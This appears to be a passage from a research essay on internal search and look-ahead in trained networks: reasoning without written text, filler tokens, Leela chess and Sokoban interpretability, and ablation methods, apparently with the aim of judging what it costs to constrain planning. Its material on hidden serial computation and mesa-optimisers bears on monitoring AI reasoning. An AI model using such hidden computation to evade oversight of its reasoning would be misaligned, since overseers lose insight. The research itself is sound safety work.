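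To get a usable estimate, the group added ten invented benchmarks with tasks of 2 to 96 hours and assumed Astra would score zero on all of them. The estimated horizon dropped to 19 minutes, with an interval of 8 minutes to an hour. Adding only one invented benchmark gives a median of more than an hour, and removing the benchmarks that Astra had nearly maxed out gives about nine minutes. The group's best guess is 15 to 40 minutes, whereas the trend up to GPT-5.5 had pointed to about seven minutes by 2028. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) also reports an increase, citing the UK AI Security Institute's suggestion that the horizon had grown about tenfold.

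Even in the 19-minute fit, human time only weakly predicts what Astra can answer directly. With b at about 0.55, the curve predicts 80% success on questions that take a person a minute and a half, and 22% on questions that take three hours. Astra's scores also differ a great deal between individual benchmarks.

| Benchmark, answered without written reasoning | GPT-5.5 | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
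| Following a chain of look-ups | 63% | 100% |
| Causal reasoning | 44% | 100% |
| ARC-AGI-1 (abstract pattern puzzles) | 28% | 92% |
| Chess puzzles | 34% | 78% |
| Sudoku | 25% | 31% |
| KenKen (number-grid puzzles) | 3% | 15% |

People often solve hard sudoku and KenKen puzzles by searching, trying a number and backing out if it leads to a contradiction. Astra's scores on both stayed low while its chain-following became perfect, which might mean that the new model follows long chains well but searches poorly. However, its chess score more than doubled, and search helps in chess. Sudoku may also be hard for other reasons, such as the number of cells to keep track of.

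Subramani (2026), in *GPT-6 Astra can do a lot of multi-hop reasoning*, wrote new questions to rule out memorised answers. In one, the model has to count the letters in the surname of the inventor Belgrade's airport is named after, then give the chemical element with that atomic number. Astra answered correctly every time, and GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier OpenAI model, did so 30% of the time. Astra's accuracy fell to 70% when Subramani replaced "Belgrade" with a description of it as the capital farthest down the Danube. It fell to 62% when he then described the Danube as the longest river through Ulm, and to 20% when he finally described Ulm as Einstein's birthplace. Sol scored 4% or less on all three longer versions.

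Each added link makes the chain longer without requiring the model to compare possible continuations. Success on these questions is therefore good evidence of serial computation without text, but little evidence about whether the model searches internally. Subramani estimates that people who know the facts would need less than two minutes for the questions Astra gets wrong, so a horizon of 15 to 40 minutes does not apply to every kind of task.

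Astra may also differ from earlier models in how it computes an immediate answer. Fortune (2026) reported that part of its architecture uses "recurrent depth", which runs the same layers several times before producing a token. According to Gizmodo, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, called the reporting "confused" but did not deny it. If the reports are right, an answer without written reasoning no longer comes from a single pass through a fixed stack of layers. Subramani suspects that looping explains much of the gain because it gives the model several chances to look up a fact and use the result in later steps, but no experiment has isolated that effect.

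### Filler tokens

An experimenter can also give a model more computation without letting it write any reasoning, by placing meaningless text, such as a row of dots or the numbers from 1 to 300, between the question and the answer. The model runs all its layers on each of these filler tokens, and later positions can read the internal values from earlier ones. In an ordinary transformer, this adds parallel computation but no layers, so the longest chain of dependent steps stays the same length.

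Greenblatt found that Opus 4.5 solved 51% of the competition problems with filler that counted to 300, and 45% without it. Lorem ipsum worked equally well, as did repeating the problem five times. This six-point gain was about an eighth of what written reasoning added. On generated arithmetic, GPT-4 gained nothing from filler, and the oldest model to benefit measurably was Claude Opus 3. Less capable models may benefit on other tasks, since *Expanding Computation Spaces of LLMs at Inference Time* (2025) reports gains of up to 12 points on multiple-choice questions among fairly small open models.

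In *Reading Between the Dots*, Brauer, Verdun and Marks (2026) studied the filler positions in two large open models, DeepSeek V3 and Kimi K2. On small systems of equations, filler raised DeepSeek's accuracy from 31% to 61%. They translated the internal values at each layer and position into the nearest tokens, much as Sandmann and colleagues read moves out of Leela's middle layers. For a question such as adding the atomic numbers of tungsten and carbon, the first number appeared early in the filler, the second later, and the sum in the last layers just before the answer. When the model got the answer wrong, both numbers were usually present but the sum was missing.

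They also tested whether the answer depends on the values stored at the filler positions. They took pairs of questions that differed only in the fact the model had to recall, and copied these values from one question into the other. The answer to the question they came from rose from about 96th to about 11th in the model's ranking of possible answers, and the model gave that answer outright in 13% of cases. So the model uses what it computes there. When they compared the filler computation with written reasoning, it looked like the model's ordinary single pass spread over more positions.

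Filler can improve a model's answers even when the model isn't using it to work on the question. In *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought*, Baherwani, Goldstein and Panda (2026) tested 13 models and found gains of up to 13 points, which depended heavily on the kind of filler, the task and the number of worked examples in the prompt. In one multiplication test with the model Qwen3-235B, the gain remained when they blocked the filler positions from reading anything before them, so the model could not have been using those positions to work on the question. They suggest that the filler may instead change where the model directs its attention.

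Adding 500 filler tokens raised Astra's score on competition mathematics by about 12 points from 77%, but adding ten lowered its score by 14 points on a set of numerical questions about strategic scheming. A single score without written reasoning may therefore be lower than the best the layers can do. A test of a constrained network would need to try several kinds and lengths of filler on both the constrained and the unconstrained model.

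### What an immediate answer contains

One of Greenblatt's problems asks in how many ways the police can handcuff an octopus's eight tentacles together in pairs. Opus 4.5 got it right without written reasoning. It may have remembered that eight objects can be paired up in 105 ways, or applied a known rule and multiplied 7 by 5 by 3. It could also have considered more than one way of counting and dropped those that failed, which would be internal search. All three methods give the same answer and receive the same score.

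Recall can be the largest contributor to a model's score without written reasoning. Greenblatt first tried well-known competition problems, and Opus 4.5 answered 80 to 90% of them correctly without written reasoning, regardless of difficulty. He took this as a sign that it had memorised them and assembled a less familiar set. On the new set, the score fell as problems got harder, which makes pure memorisation unlikely but is equally consistent with learned heuristics and search. Brauer and colleagues get closer to detecting search by decoding intermediate values, but their tasks have only one route to the answer, so they found steps along that route and had no rejected alternatives to look for.

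Opus 4.5 scores 45% when it has to answer immediately, so removing its internal search could lower that score by at most 45 percentage points, and might not lower it at all. A model that can do longer tasks without written reasoning could lose more, but the minimum loss is still zero, because all the added ability might come from recall and heuristics.

The 45 points that written reasoning adds don't show how far the score would fall without internal search. If internal search were removed from Opus 4.5, the model might solve 43% of the problems without written reasoning and 90% with it, or it might solve 20% and 50%. Greenblatt's measurements are compatible with both cases, but internal search would be nearly worthless in the first and very valuable in the second. A developer who concluded from the doubled score that the layers could do without search would be assuming the first case without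 evidence.

The second case is possible because each written token comes out of a forward pass, and planning inside that pass can shape the text. A model writing verse, for example, can settle on a rhyme before it writes the line that leads up to it. Small losses per step can also add up. A model that gets each of 20 written steps right 99% of the time finishes without an error in 82% of attempts. At 98% per step, the figure is 67%. A model that checks its work and corrects mistakes would lose less, and written reasoning might replace some of the missing internal search by laying out the alternatives in text. How much it replaces depends on whether the constrained model can still identify the better of the written alternatives.

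## Evidence of look-ahead inside trained networks

Researchers who have a network's weights can look for internal search directly, by reading any internal value during a forward pass or by overwriting values partway through and seeing how the output changes. They have done both with chess networks, an agent that solves box-pushing puzzles, and language models. The chess and box-pushing networks look ahead in at least some situations, even with no search program attached. The evidence from language models is more mixed.

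### Later moves in Leela's layers

Jenner and colleagues studied Leela's policy network alone, with one forward pass per position. They started from 900,000 Lichess tactics puzzles, each with a single winning move and a record of the best play for both sides. The solver makes a first move, the opponent replies, and the solver plays a follow-up. In one example, White puts a knight on g6, a pawn must capture it, and a rook gives checkmate on h4.

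"Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network" looked for positions that rules of thumb would get wrong. It discarded every puzzle in which a tiny Leela network, with 390,000 parameters, gave more than 10% probability to any of the solver's moves. It also discarded puzzles in which the large network gave any of those moves less than 50%, because there is little reason to expect a network that misses the solution to represent it. Finally, it kept only puzzles in which the tiny network expected the opponent's reply, so that each had one clear line. This left about 22,500 puzzles, or 2.5% of the original set.

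The main experiment was activation patching, which needs a second position that looks almost the same but has a different answer. A program generated a few hundred variants of each puzzle by adding a pawn, removing one or shifting a piece. It kept variants that cut the large network's probability for the old solution below 10% while barely changing the tiny network's output. Jenner and colleagues then ran the large network on the original puzzle, replaced the internal values at one square in one layer with those from the variant, and let the pass continue. They measured the damage as the fall in the log odds of the right move,

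log(p / (1 − p))

where p is the probability that the network gives the move.

In layer 10, patching the square where the follow-up lands lowered the log odds by 1.88 on average, enough to cut a move's probability from 50% to 13%. Among the 61 squares with no obvious or expected role, the most damaging one in each puzzle lowered the log odds by only 0.55 on average. The three excluded squares were the altered square and the landing squares of the first move and the follow-up.

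The square where patching has the largest effect changes with depth. In the early layers it is the altered square, the only place where the two inputs differ. In the middle layers it is the follow-up move's square, and near the end it is the first move's landing square, which the policy head reads there. Patching the square of the opponent's reply had little effect, and Jenner and colleagues are unsure why.

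For the follow-up to influence the first move, information has to travel between their squares, and in a transformer attention heads carry it. Each of Leela's 360 heads has a 64 by 64 table of weights that determines how much information every square receives from every other square. When Jenner and colleagues patched the heads one at a time, one head in the twelfth layer had a far larger effect than the rest. In 29.8% of puzzles, the largest of that head's 4,096 weights was the one that determines how much the first move's square receives from the follow-up's square.

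They set that single weight to zero and left the network's other roughly 1.5 million attention weights unchanged. In more than 10% of puzzles, the log odds of the right move fell by more than 1.5, enough to lower a move's probability from 50% to 18%. Zeroing the other 4,095 weights in the same head had a much smaller effect.

Other heads seem to compute what the follow-up would achieve. Jenner and colleagues identified 78 heads whose weights resemble the legal moves of a knight, bishop or rook. In puzzles with longer solutions, they stopped the heads for the relevant piece from reading from the follow-up's square. In the example above, the rook heads could no longer pass on what a rook on h4 would attack. The log odds fell by at least 1.5 in 60% of these puzzles. Blocking the heads for other pieces made little difference.

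Finally, they trained a probe to find the follow-up's landing square. For each square y, it computes the score

(U h_y) · (V h_t) + c

Here h_y is the list of 768 internal values at square y, h_t is the list at the first move's landing square, and training fits the matrices U and V and the constant c. The probe picks the square with the highest score. With values taken after layer 12, it was right in 92% of puzzles not used in its training. A probe trained on a copy of Leela with random weights was right in 15%, so most of the information must come from what Leela learned.

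The three results support each other, but they come mostly from an unusual kind of position. In 83% of the filtered puzzles, up from 47% before filtering, the opponent captures on the square where the first move landed, usually because the solver has sacrificed a piece. In puzzles without such a capture, the effects are generally much weaker, and the single attention weight matters less than the rest of its head.

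### Longer lines and rival moves

Cruz extended the analysis to longer puzzles and reported look-ahead up to the seventh move, which is the solver's fourth because the count includes the opponent's replies. The signal fades quickly with distance. For the seventh move, a probe did only slightly better on Leela than on a network with random weights, and patching the move's landing square had a small effect. The evidence for the fifth move is stronger, although it depends on the type of puzzle.

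Cruz sorted the puzzles by which moves land on the same square. The attention head that Jenner and colleagues found matters most when the opponent captures the piece that has just moved and the follow-up lands elsewhere. It also matters more in puzzles that end in checkmate. In some longer puzzles that don't end in checkmate, a different head in the same layer matters more. When the first move, reply and follow-up all land on different squares, no single head stands out.

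Jenner and colleagues tested only one line of play per puzzle, so their results could not show whether Leela compares lines. Cruz looked for puzzles in which Leela gives each of two first moves at least 30% probability and the continuation after each is clear. Only 609 of about four million puzzles met all the conditions. Patching the landing square of one candidate's follow-up often made Leela more likely to choose the other candidate. Leela therefore represents something about what follows both moves.

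Cruz's result could still come from something weaker than search. A policy network's probabilities must add up to one, so lowering one move's score raises the probability of the others, even in a network made entirely of heuristics. The same result would appear if the layers worked out each line separately and the two scores were combined only when the network converted them to probabilities. The evidence of comparison would be stronger if information about one line changed the other move's score before that final step.

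Lin, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer*, examined how separate the lines are in BT4, a newer and stronger Leela network. They approximated each layer with thousands of sparse features, many of which match something recognisable on the board, such as an enemy knight or the squares a rook defends. For each of the network's two most probable moves, they collected the 100 features that most affected its probability. Of all the features in the two sets combined, 7.05% on average were in both. This overlap was 1.63% when the network strongly preferred one move and 8.39% when it had no clear preference. Two random sets would overlap by 0.17%.

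They also removed individual features and measured how later features responded. In positions where the network was confident, later features supporting the same move as the removed feature changed by 67.1% on average, and those supporting the rival move changed by 1.8%. The network seems to work out competing lines in parallel, with little exchange between them. Part of this separation comes from the network's design, though. The policy head scores a move from its starting and landing squares, so moves on different squares would use partly different features even without look-ahead.

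On a puzzle with the same knight sacrifice and rook mate as the example above, Lin and colleagues found features for the rook's attack on h4 that influenced the choice of the knight move. This adds evidence of look-ahead from a second network and a second method, although the detailed account covers only a handful of positions.

Another of their positions shows how far the network can be from systematic search. White can give checkmate at once by capturing on h7 with the queen, but BT4 gave this move 28.8% and a pawn capture 35.8%. Removing White's pawn on g2, which is irrelevant to the mate, raised the mating move to 91.7%. Leaving the pawn on the board and switching off a feature that detects it had almost the same effect. Lin and colleagues think the network gave too much weight to the safety of its own position. A one-move search using the rules of chess would have found the mate. Such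 misses are rare, since BT4 solved 99.6% of mates in one. Sandmann and colleagues also report puzzles that Leela solves in its middle layers but gets wrong at the output.

### Plans in a box-pushing game

Sokoban is a puzzle in which an agent pushes boxes around a walled grid until each one stands on a target. Boxes cannot be pulled, so one careless push can make a level unsolvable. Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, studied an agent that learned the game by trial and error over 250 million steps, with no built-in planner or explicit model of how the game works.

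The agent uses a recurrent architecture that Guez and colleagues introduced in 2019. Recurrence gives it the kind of memory that Hubinger and colleagues expected to favour learned search, and it runs three rounds of computation before each action.

Bush and colleagues say that an agent plans if it forms sequences of possible future actions, evaluates them by predicting their consequences, and lets the result influence what it does. They tested these conditions in turn. For each square of the grid, they trained small probes, with 160 parameters each, to predict from the agent's internal values whether the agent would step onto the square again and from which direction, and whether it would push a box off it and in which direction. These probes did far better than similar ones given the board instead. Drawn as arrows on the grid, the first set's predictions mostly formed connected routes from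 boxes to targets.

The routes develop while the agent computes. In the examples Bush and colleagues show, several grow at once, forward from boxes and backward from targets. In one level, the agent first plans a direct route that turns out to be impossible, then replaces it with a longer one. In another, it changes which target a box should go to. When Bush and colleagues forced the agent to stand still for five steps, giving it 15 extra rounds of computation, the decoded plans became more accurate.

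To test whether the plans control behaviour, they built levels with a short route, which the agent normally takes, and a long one. They added the pattern that the probe associates with "never" to the agent's internal values along the short route, and the pattern for the correct direction at the start of the long one. The intervention counted as a success if the agent then solved the level by the long route. As a control, they repeated the intervention with patterns from untrained probes.

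| Layer | Agent's own route: trained probe | Agent's own route: random probe | Box's route: trained probe | Box's route: random probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

Clearly, the values that the probes read help steer the agent over many steps. Later work has traced such plans to parts of the network called path channels. The evidence that the agent evaluates alternatives is weaker. It consists mainly of individual levels in which a plan improves, and Bush and colleagues call these examples suggestive. Still, replacing a blocked route with an open one is closer to search than anything in the Leela experiments.

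They also followed the agent through its first 50 million steps of training. As its internal values came to encode plans more clearly, having time to think helped it solve more additional levels. That gain measures how much more computation helps an agent that already plans, not how many levels the agent would solve if it couldn't plan at all.

In *Can AI Agents Make Open-Ended Scientific Discovery?*, Du and Chung (2026) gave a team of AI agents the research question and a trained Sokoban agent but withheld the 2025 results. The team recovered an average of 8.33 of the 11 findings. It did best on the probing results and did not find the search from both ends. This is only a weak replication, because Chung worked on both studies and the agents' language models may have been trained on the original paper. Still, the result suggests that plans are easier to detect in the Sokoban agent than the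 procedure that produces them.

Bush and colleagues also found signs of planning in a simpler game, Mini PacMan, and in a more ordinary, non-recurrent Sokoban agent. They leave open whether a generic agent would learn to plan in a generic environment. Sokoban is not a generic environment, because it penalizes short-sighted moves unusually heavily.

### Rhymes chosen in advance

In 2025 Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic reported that when Claude 3.5 Haiku writes a rhyming couplet, it chooses the second line's rhyme word at the line break, before it starts that line, rather than looking for a rhyme when it reaches the end.

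Their case study prompted *What's the plan?* (2026), which divides the claim into two parts. In forward planning, the model represents the rhyme at the end of the first line. In backward planning, it uses that representation to choose the words that lead up to the rhyme. A model could do the first without the second. The paper reports evidence of planning in 23 open models with 1 to 32 billion parameters.

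Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, tested whether Qwen-3 models plan ahead when writing rhyming couplets. At the end of the first line, they suppressed the internal features for the original rhyme and added features for a different one. In the larger models, with 8 to 14 billion parameters, the second line then ended on the new rhyme, which is good evidence of forward planning.

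The evidence for backward planning was mixed. When the unaltered model continued from the words that the altered model had written before the rhyme, it returned to the original rhyme in nearly 60% of cases, compared with almost every time when it continued from its own words. The altered model had apparently written words that suited the original rhyme less well. However, it was just as likely to reach the new rhyme after the unaltered model's words as after its own, so any preparation made little difference to the result.

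*Where's the Plan?* (2026) also found that probes at the line break and at the last word of the first line predicted the coming rhyme much better than probes within the second line. This signal emerged as models got larger in the Qwen, Gemma and Llama families. The paper calls these representations "planning-compatible", which is suitably cautious because a probe shows that information is present but not whether the model uses it.

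*Planning or Improvisation?* (2026) reports the opposite result for smaller open models. Across 8,640 composed lines, no intervention at the line break changed the rhyme, but the same interventions did change it when applied as the model wrote the rhyme word. At the line break, they almost completely determined the next word, and the effect had vanished six words later. An earlier version claimed to refute planning, but after reviewers criticized it, the paper now says only that the finding was "not recovered".

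One explanation is that the tested models are too small to plan. They are hundreds of times smaller than Claude 3.5 Haiku by the paper's estimate, and planning may appear somewhere between 2.6 billion parameters and Haiku's size. This fits with Hanna and Ameisen's results, though less well with signs of planning in models as small as one billion parameters. The other explanation is that the models plan in a form that the paper's feature dictionary doesn't capture.

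Choosing a rhyme in advance is look-ahead, but it need not involve search. A model could pick the word "light" by association and then write a line that ends with it, without comparing it with alternatives such as "night".

### What probes and patching miss

Probing and patching can give different results on the same network. Cruz's probes accurately predicted the opponent's future moves from Leela's internal values, but patching the squares of those moves had little direct effect. The information may influence the output indirectly, or the network may not use it to choose its move. In either case, relying on one method alone would be misleading.

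Patching and ablation can also underestimate a function that the network performs in several places. In the position with the overlooked mate, the queen needs a bishop to cover h7. Lin and colleagues found three features in different layers that carry this information. Cutting the relevant link in all three lowered the probability of the mating move only from 28.75% to 23.35%. When they made the features negative, the probability fell to 0.7%. Neither figure is the bishop's true contribution, because the cut may have left other copies of the information in place and the negative values gave the network false information.

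Reading the 1.88 from Jenner's patching as a cost raises a similar problem. The patched-in values come from a position in which the old solution is bad, so they give the network evidence against the right move. A network without look-ahead would have no such evidence either way and would have to fall back on heuristics, but it might still find the move. As Jenner and colleagues intended, the experiment shows that the network's output depends on the follow-up's square.

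A network whose output depends causally on future moves could still be a very good pattern matcher. Leela may have learned that a knight sacrifice on g6 and a rook on h4 belong together, and may store both squares when the pattern appears. Cruz concedes that the results cannot settle whether this is planning or sophisticated pattern matching. He suggests testing positions unlike those in the training data, or chess with slightly altered rules, where stored patterns should be less useful. None of the experiments on Leela identifies an internal goal that the network uses to rank complete lines.

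Failing to find look-ahead is harder to interpret than finding it. *What Is the Minimum Architecture for Prolepsis?* (2026) explains that its method for locating planning works on rhymes because small language models have distinct features for groups of rhyming words, probably from verse in their training data. The researchers found no similar features for code or cooking, so they could not apply the method there, but they note that the models may still plan in those areas. This limitation would also make it hard to confirm that a constrained network contains no internal search.

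### Why selected puzzles cannot give an average cost

Jenner and colleagues state that they do not claim Leela looks ahead in every position. Their filter was the right choice for finding out whether it ever does, and it makes the puzzles unsuitable for estimating how much playing strength depends on it. Suppose somebody trained a comparable network without internal search and tested both on all 900,000 puzzles. The total loss in accuracy would be

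0.025 a + 0.975 b

where a is the loss on the filtered puzzles and b is the loss on all the others. If the constrained network failed half of the filtered puzzles, a would be 50 percentage points, but this would contribute only 1.25 points to the total. With b at 5, the total would be about 6 points. With b at −2, because the constrained network had put its layers to better use on easier positions, it would come out ahead by 0.7 points. The filtered puzzles give no information about b, which has 39 times the weight.

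The filtered puzzles would also give a biased estimate of a. The large network solves all of them by construction, so no change to it can raise its score. A second unconstrained network, trained identically from a different random start, would probably miss some of them, and someone comparing the two carelessly would attribute those misses to a lack of search. The filter also removes every position in which look-ahead misleads the network, for example because it follows a tempting line and overlooks the refutation.

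The tiny network causes a further problem because it has only 390,000 parameters, against 109 million in the large one, and so lacks chess knowledge as well as any capacity for look-ahead. It may fail some of the 22,500 puzzles because they require a pattern that only the larger network has room to store. The large network would still solve those puzzles without look-ahead.

Using all the Lichess puzzles would remove the selection by network, but every puzzle would still have exactly one winning move. In many real game positions, several moves are about equally good, so a network that misses the best one loses little or nothing.

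## Disabling planning parts of a trained network

Jenner and colleagues cut a single attention weight in Leela to test whether its choice of move depends on a later move. A larger experiment would disable all the parts that plan and count how many problems the network still solves. Experiments of this kind come closer than any other existing evidence to measuring how much capability is lost when planning is suppressed, because they change the inside of the network and leave everything outside it alone. The Sokoban agent is the best network to try this on, since its planning parts are easier to find than Leela's.

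### How the Sokoban network builds a route

In *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) worked out how a network stores and builds its plans. The network has the same design as the one Bush and colleagues probed. Each of its three layers has 32 channels, and each channel is a grid of numbers laid out like the board. The researchers examined all 96 channels by hand and found that 59, which they call path channels, record future routes. In a channel for pushing right, a high number on a square means the agent will push a box right from there at some later step. Some path channels cover roughly the next ten moves and others cover moves ten to fifty steps ahead, so the network can store a plan that sends two boxes through the same square in different directions. The remaining 37 channels hold the next action or the positions of targets, or have no meaning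 the researchers could identify.

The network builds routes with kernels, small grids of weights that compute a square's new value from the values around it. One set of kernels takes the picture of the board as input and marks a few squares beside the boxes, the targets and the agent. Plan extension kernels then lengthen these short segments one square at a time, which produces the growth from both ends that Bush and colleagues observed. The kernels that extend a route straight ahead have larger weights than those that turn it, so a route continues straight until something blocks it.

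The same kernels prune routes that fail. A wall puts a negative value into the path channel, and the kernels carry that value back along the route and erase its last few squares. A turn that was weaker at an earlier junction then becomes the strongest option, and the route grows that way. Taufeeque and colleagues tested this in a level where a route ran into a wall. When they forced the negative value at the wall to be positive, the network drew its route straight through the wall. They repeated the change on cases from 512 levels. It preserved squares that the network would otherwise have erased, succeeding in 85% of cases for long-term path channels and 49% for short-term ones.

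If two routes for the same box are open, the channels for different directions suppress each other until one route remains. This is usually the route that connects box and target first, which is not always the shorter one. In a test level with routes of 13 and 7 squares, the researchers drew in all but two squares of each, and the network took the longer route. Training deducted 0.1 from the reward for every step, so the network's criterion for choosing a route differs slightly from the reward it was trained on. Taufeeque and colleagues therefore present the network as a real example of a mesa-optimiser. Whether or not that label fits, the network does compare possible continuations before it acts.

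### Clearing the stored plan

The network keeps its path channels from one move to the next, so it can continue improving a plan while it acts. To remove this memory from a chosen set of channels, Taufeeque and colleagues set the stored values to zero and recomputed them from the preceding observation alone, which left each channel with only what one step of computation could produce. In separate tests, they replaced whole parts of the memory system with their average values.

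| Part of the network | Replacement | Fall in solve rate |
|---|---|---|
| All 59 path channels | Recomputed from one observation | 57.6% |
| 37 path channels picked at random | Recomputed from one observation | 41.3% |
| The 37 other channels | Recomputed from one observation | 10.5% |
| Forget gates, which control how much old memory each layer keeps | Average value | 2.7% |
| Cell state, a second memory store | Average value | 21.3% |
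| Hidden state, or any one of the other three gates | Average value | 100% |

These figures are for levels of medium difficulty. They seem to be relative to the original solve rate, because a fall of 100% means the network solved no levels. If so, clearing all the path channels cut the solve rate to about 42% of its original value.

Clearing 37 path channels did about four times as much damage as clearing the 37 others, so the number of channels cannot explain the difference. But the control is weak, because the other channels mostly hold information that the network recomputes at every step, and wiping what they carry over hardly changes them. The 10.5% reflects how little long-term memory sits outside the path channels, rather than how much a disturbance of that size harms a network in general.

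The 57.6% measures what the network loses by forgetting its plans, but the network could still make new ones at every move because the kernels that start, extend, prune and choose routes all stayed in place. These plans would not have reached very far, because a kernel moves information only one square per application. On a large level, routes took four steps to grow seven to ten squares out from the box and the target. But the playing area in the test levels is only eight squares wide, and many useful routes are short. The network may have relied as much on replanning as on heuristics in the levels it still solved.

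For the same design, showing the network its first observation ten times, so that it can plan before it moves, raises the solve rate by only 4.7%. That is the gain from a little more planning at the start, while the 57.6% is the loss from not being able to keep the results, so neither figure measures the value of planning as a whole.

Disabling the extension kernels would prevent replanning too. In a similar intervention on a single level, Taufeeque and colleagues zeroed the kernels through which the "down" and "right" channels suppress each other, and both routes stayed active. Zeroing every extension kernel would come closer to a network without internal search. But it would also leave the path channels nearly empty, which never happened in training, so a collapse might come from that and not from the missing plans. Replacing the hidden state with its average produced a similarly ambiguous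 collapse, because the hidden state carries plans but also passes the next action to the part of the network that outputs it.

### Look-ahead that does not decide the move

Nobody has a complete list of the parts of Leela that look ahead. But the layer-by-layer ratings from Sandmann and colleagues are also ablation results, because reading out a move early amounts to setting the outputs of all later layers to zero. Reading out a move from the input alone, before the squares have exchanged any information, gives a rating of 351. The rating is 1,117 after twelve layers, and the last three layers raise it by 1,151 points to 2,268.

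The 1,151 points do not measure the effect of look-ahead alone, because cutting off the late layers removes more than look-ahead. In these layers, information about the follow-up move reaches the square of the first move, but the layers also turn the internal values into a form that the policy head can read. Until about the twelfth layer, the network's ranking of the moves has almost no correlation with its final ranking.

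Sandmann and colleagues call a puzzle "forgotten" if Leela solves it in its middle layers but gets it wrong at the output. Using filters like those of Jenner and colleagues, they collected 8,648 forgotten puzzles and 23,601 that the network solves. The winning line involves a sacrifice in 87% of the forgotten puzzles, and in 68% of them the network plays a quiet move instead. Its own value head nearly always rates the position after the right move higher than the one after the move it chose.

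Look-ahead in these puzzles works much as it does elsewhere. A probe finds the follow-up move with up to 79% accuracy, compared with 90% on solved puzzles, and patching the follow-up's square still has an effect. In 63% of the forgotten puzzles, the network loses the solution only at the last feed-forward step, the part of the final layer that processes each square separately.

Sandmann and colleagues suspected that a learned preference for safe play was overriding the solution. They computed which change to the network's internal values would make its output give more weight to reducing the opponent's threats, then applied the opposite change after the fourteenth of the fifteen layers. On 10,000 general puzzles, the network gained 519 solutions and lost 129. It also recovered 71.7% of the forgotten puzzles they had not used to choose the setting. Random changes of the same kind had far less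 effect.

On a forgotten puzzle, the bare network already plays the wrong move, so a constraint that eliminated its look-ahead would not lower its accuracy there, even though every test for look-ahead would come out positive. Someone who judged the value of look-ahead by the strength of the internal signal would badly overestimate how much the constraint would lower accuracy.

Losing the look-ahead could still harm the full engine. In one forgotten mate in two, cutting the attention weight that Jenner and colleagues identified lowered the right move's probability from 5.8% to 1.0%. Without search, the network misses the mate either way, but the search program's exploration bonus for the move would be nearly six times smaller. The full engine would probably need extra search more often than it would miss a win, since the unaltered engine finds the right first move in 54% of forgotten puzzles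 with a budget of 8 positions and in 99% with 2,048.

The measured damage also depends heavily on the test. If Leela picks its move after the fourteenth layer, it finds the right first move in 43.7% of the forgotten puzzles and 76.7% of the solved ones. Over both sets, its success falls from 73% to 68%. The same cut lowers its rating in whole games by 598 points, so testing the ablation only on those puzzles would have missed most of the damage.

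### Four terms between damage and cost

The damage from an ablation differs from the capability cost in ways that simple bookkeeping can separate. Let S be what a trained network would lose if all its internal search vanished and nothing else changed. An ablation usually misses some of that search, and what it misses is still worth L. It also destroys other functions that share the same parts, worth F, and feeds later layers values that they never met in training, which does further harm H. So, roughly,

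damage = S − L + F + H

A network trained without internal search from the start could win back some amount R by reusing the spare capacity. Its loss is the capability cost:

capability cost = S − R

Subtracting one from the other gives

damage − capability cost = F + H + R − L

Shared functions, unfamiliar values and the lack of retraining all inflate the figure, and leftover search deflates it. These terms interact in a real network, so adding them up is only a guide to the direction of each effect. The sum still shows that the Sokoban result is compatible with a wide range of capability costs. If the replanning that survived accounts for 30% of the solve rate and the other three terms total 10%, the capability cost is about 78%. If those two values are swapped, it is about 38%.

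### The choice of replacement value

An experimenter who switches off part of a network has to replace its output with something, usually zero, its average value, or its value on another randomly chosen input. *Optimal ablation for interpretability* (Li and Janson, 2024) divides the resulting damage into deletion and spoofing. Deletion is the loss of the information the part carried about the present input. Spoofing, the H in the bookkeeping above, is harm from the replacement itself, which can make the network treat the input as a different one or combine signals that never occur together.

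To reduce spoofing, they look for the constant a* that does the least harm, which is the value of a that minimises

the average over inputs x of L(M(x, a), M(x))

Here M(x) is the intact network's output, M(x, a) is its output with the part fixed at a, and L measures how far apart the two are. No replacement chosen independently of the input can have a lower average loss than the best constant, because a random replacement is a mixture of constants and its average loss is a weighted average of theirs.

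Li and Janson tried this on GPT-2 small, an early language model, with sentences in which Mary and John go to the store and one of them hands something to the other. The model has to name the recipient. For the median part of the network, the best constant did 33% as much damage as the average value, 18% as much as a value from a random other input, and 11% as much as zero. At least two thirds of the damage measured by the standard methods was therefore spoofing, and with zeros it was nearly nine tenths. *Extracting Interpretable Task-Specific Circuits from Large Language Models for Faster Inference* (2024) cut a model down to the parts that a task needs and also found zeros too harsh, because they required keeping more parts to maintain good performance.

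By this standard, the path-channel experiment is careful, because it replaced the stored values with values computed from a real observation. The layer-by-layer ratings of Leela are at the other extreme, because they come from replacing whole layers with zeros.

Zero can even strengthen the signal that it is supposed to remove. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, studied four language models that judge statements true or false. In each model, one or two neurons carried a little over half of the verdict. For any replacement value v, they calculate a dose

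λ = 2(m − v) / Δ

where m is the midpoint between the neuron's values on a statement and on its opposite, and Δ is its value on the opposite minus its value on the statement. A dose of 1 is the normal signal, 0 is neutral and −1 is the signal for the opposite statement. Suppose a neuron has the value 2 on a true statement and 4 on the false version. Then m is 3 and Δ is 2, and setting the neuron to zero gives a dose of 3, three times the normal evidence that the statement is true. On the false version, the same zero gives a dose of −3. The experimenter thinks the signal is off, but it is strongly on in both cases, and on the false statement it points the wrong way.

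### When other parts take over

The measured damage can also be too small because the rest of the network compensates. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, found that disabling one attention layer of a language model caused another to make up some of the loss. This happened even in models trained without dropout, a technique that switches off random units during training and so encourages redundancy. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) extended the finding to single attention heads in several models, although the amount of repair varied a lot between heads.

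*Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from the same GPT-2 task. Three attention heads do much of the copying of the right name to the output. The intact model favours the right name over the wrong one by a margin of 2.57, and removing all three heads changes that margin by only 0.28 because eight other heads compensate. Removing both groups together caused 1.9 times the sum of the damage from removing each group alone.

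To find such backups, they measure how much a part's importance grows once the main parts are gone:

growth = effect of removing the part after the main parts − effect of removing it from the intact network

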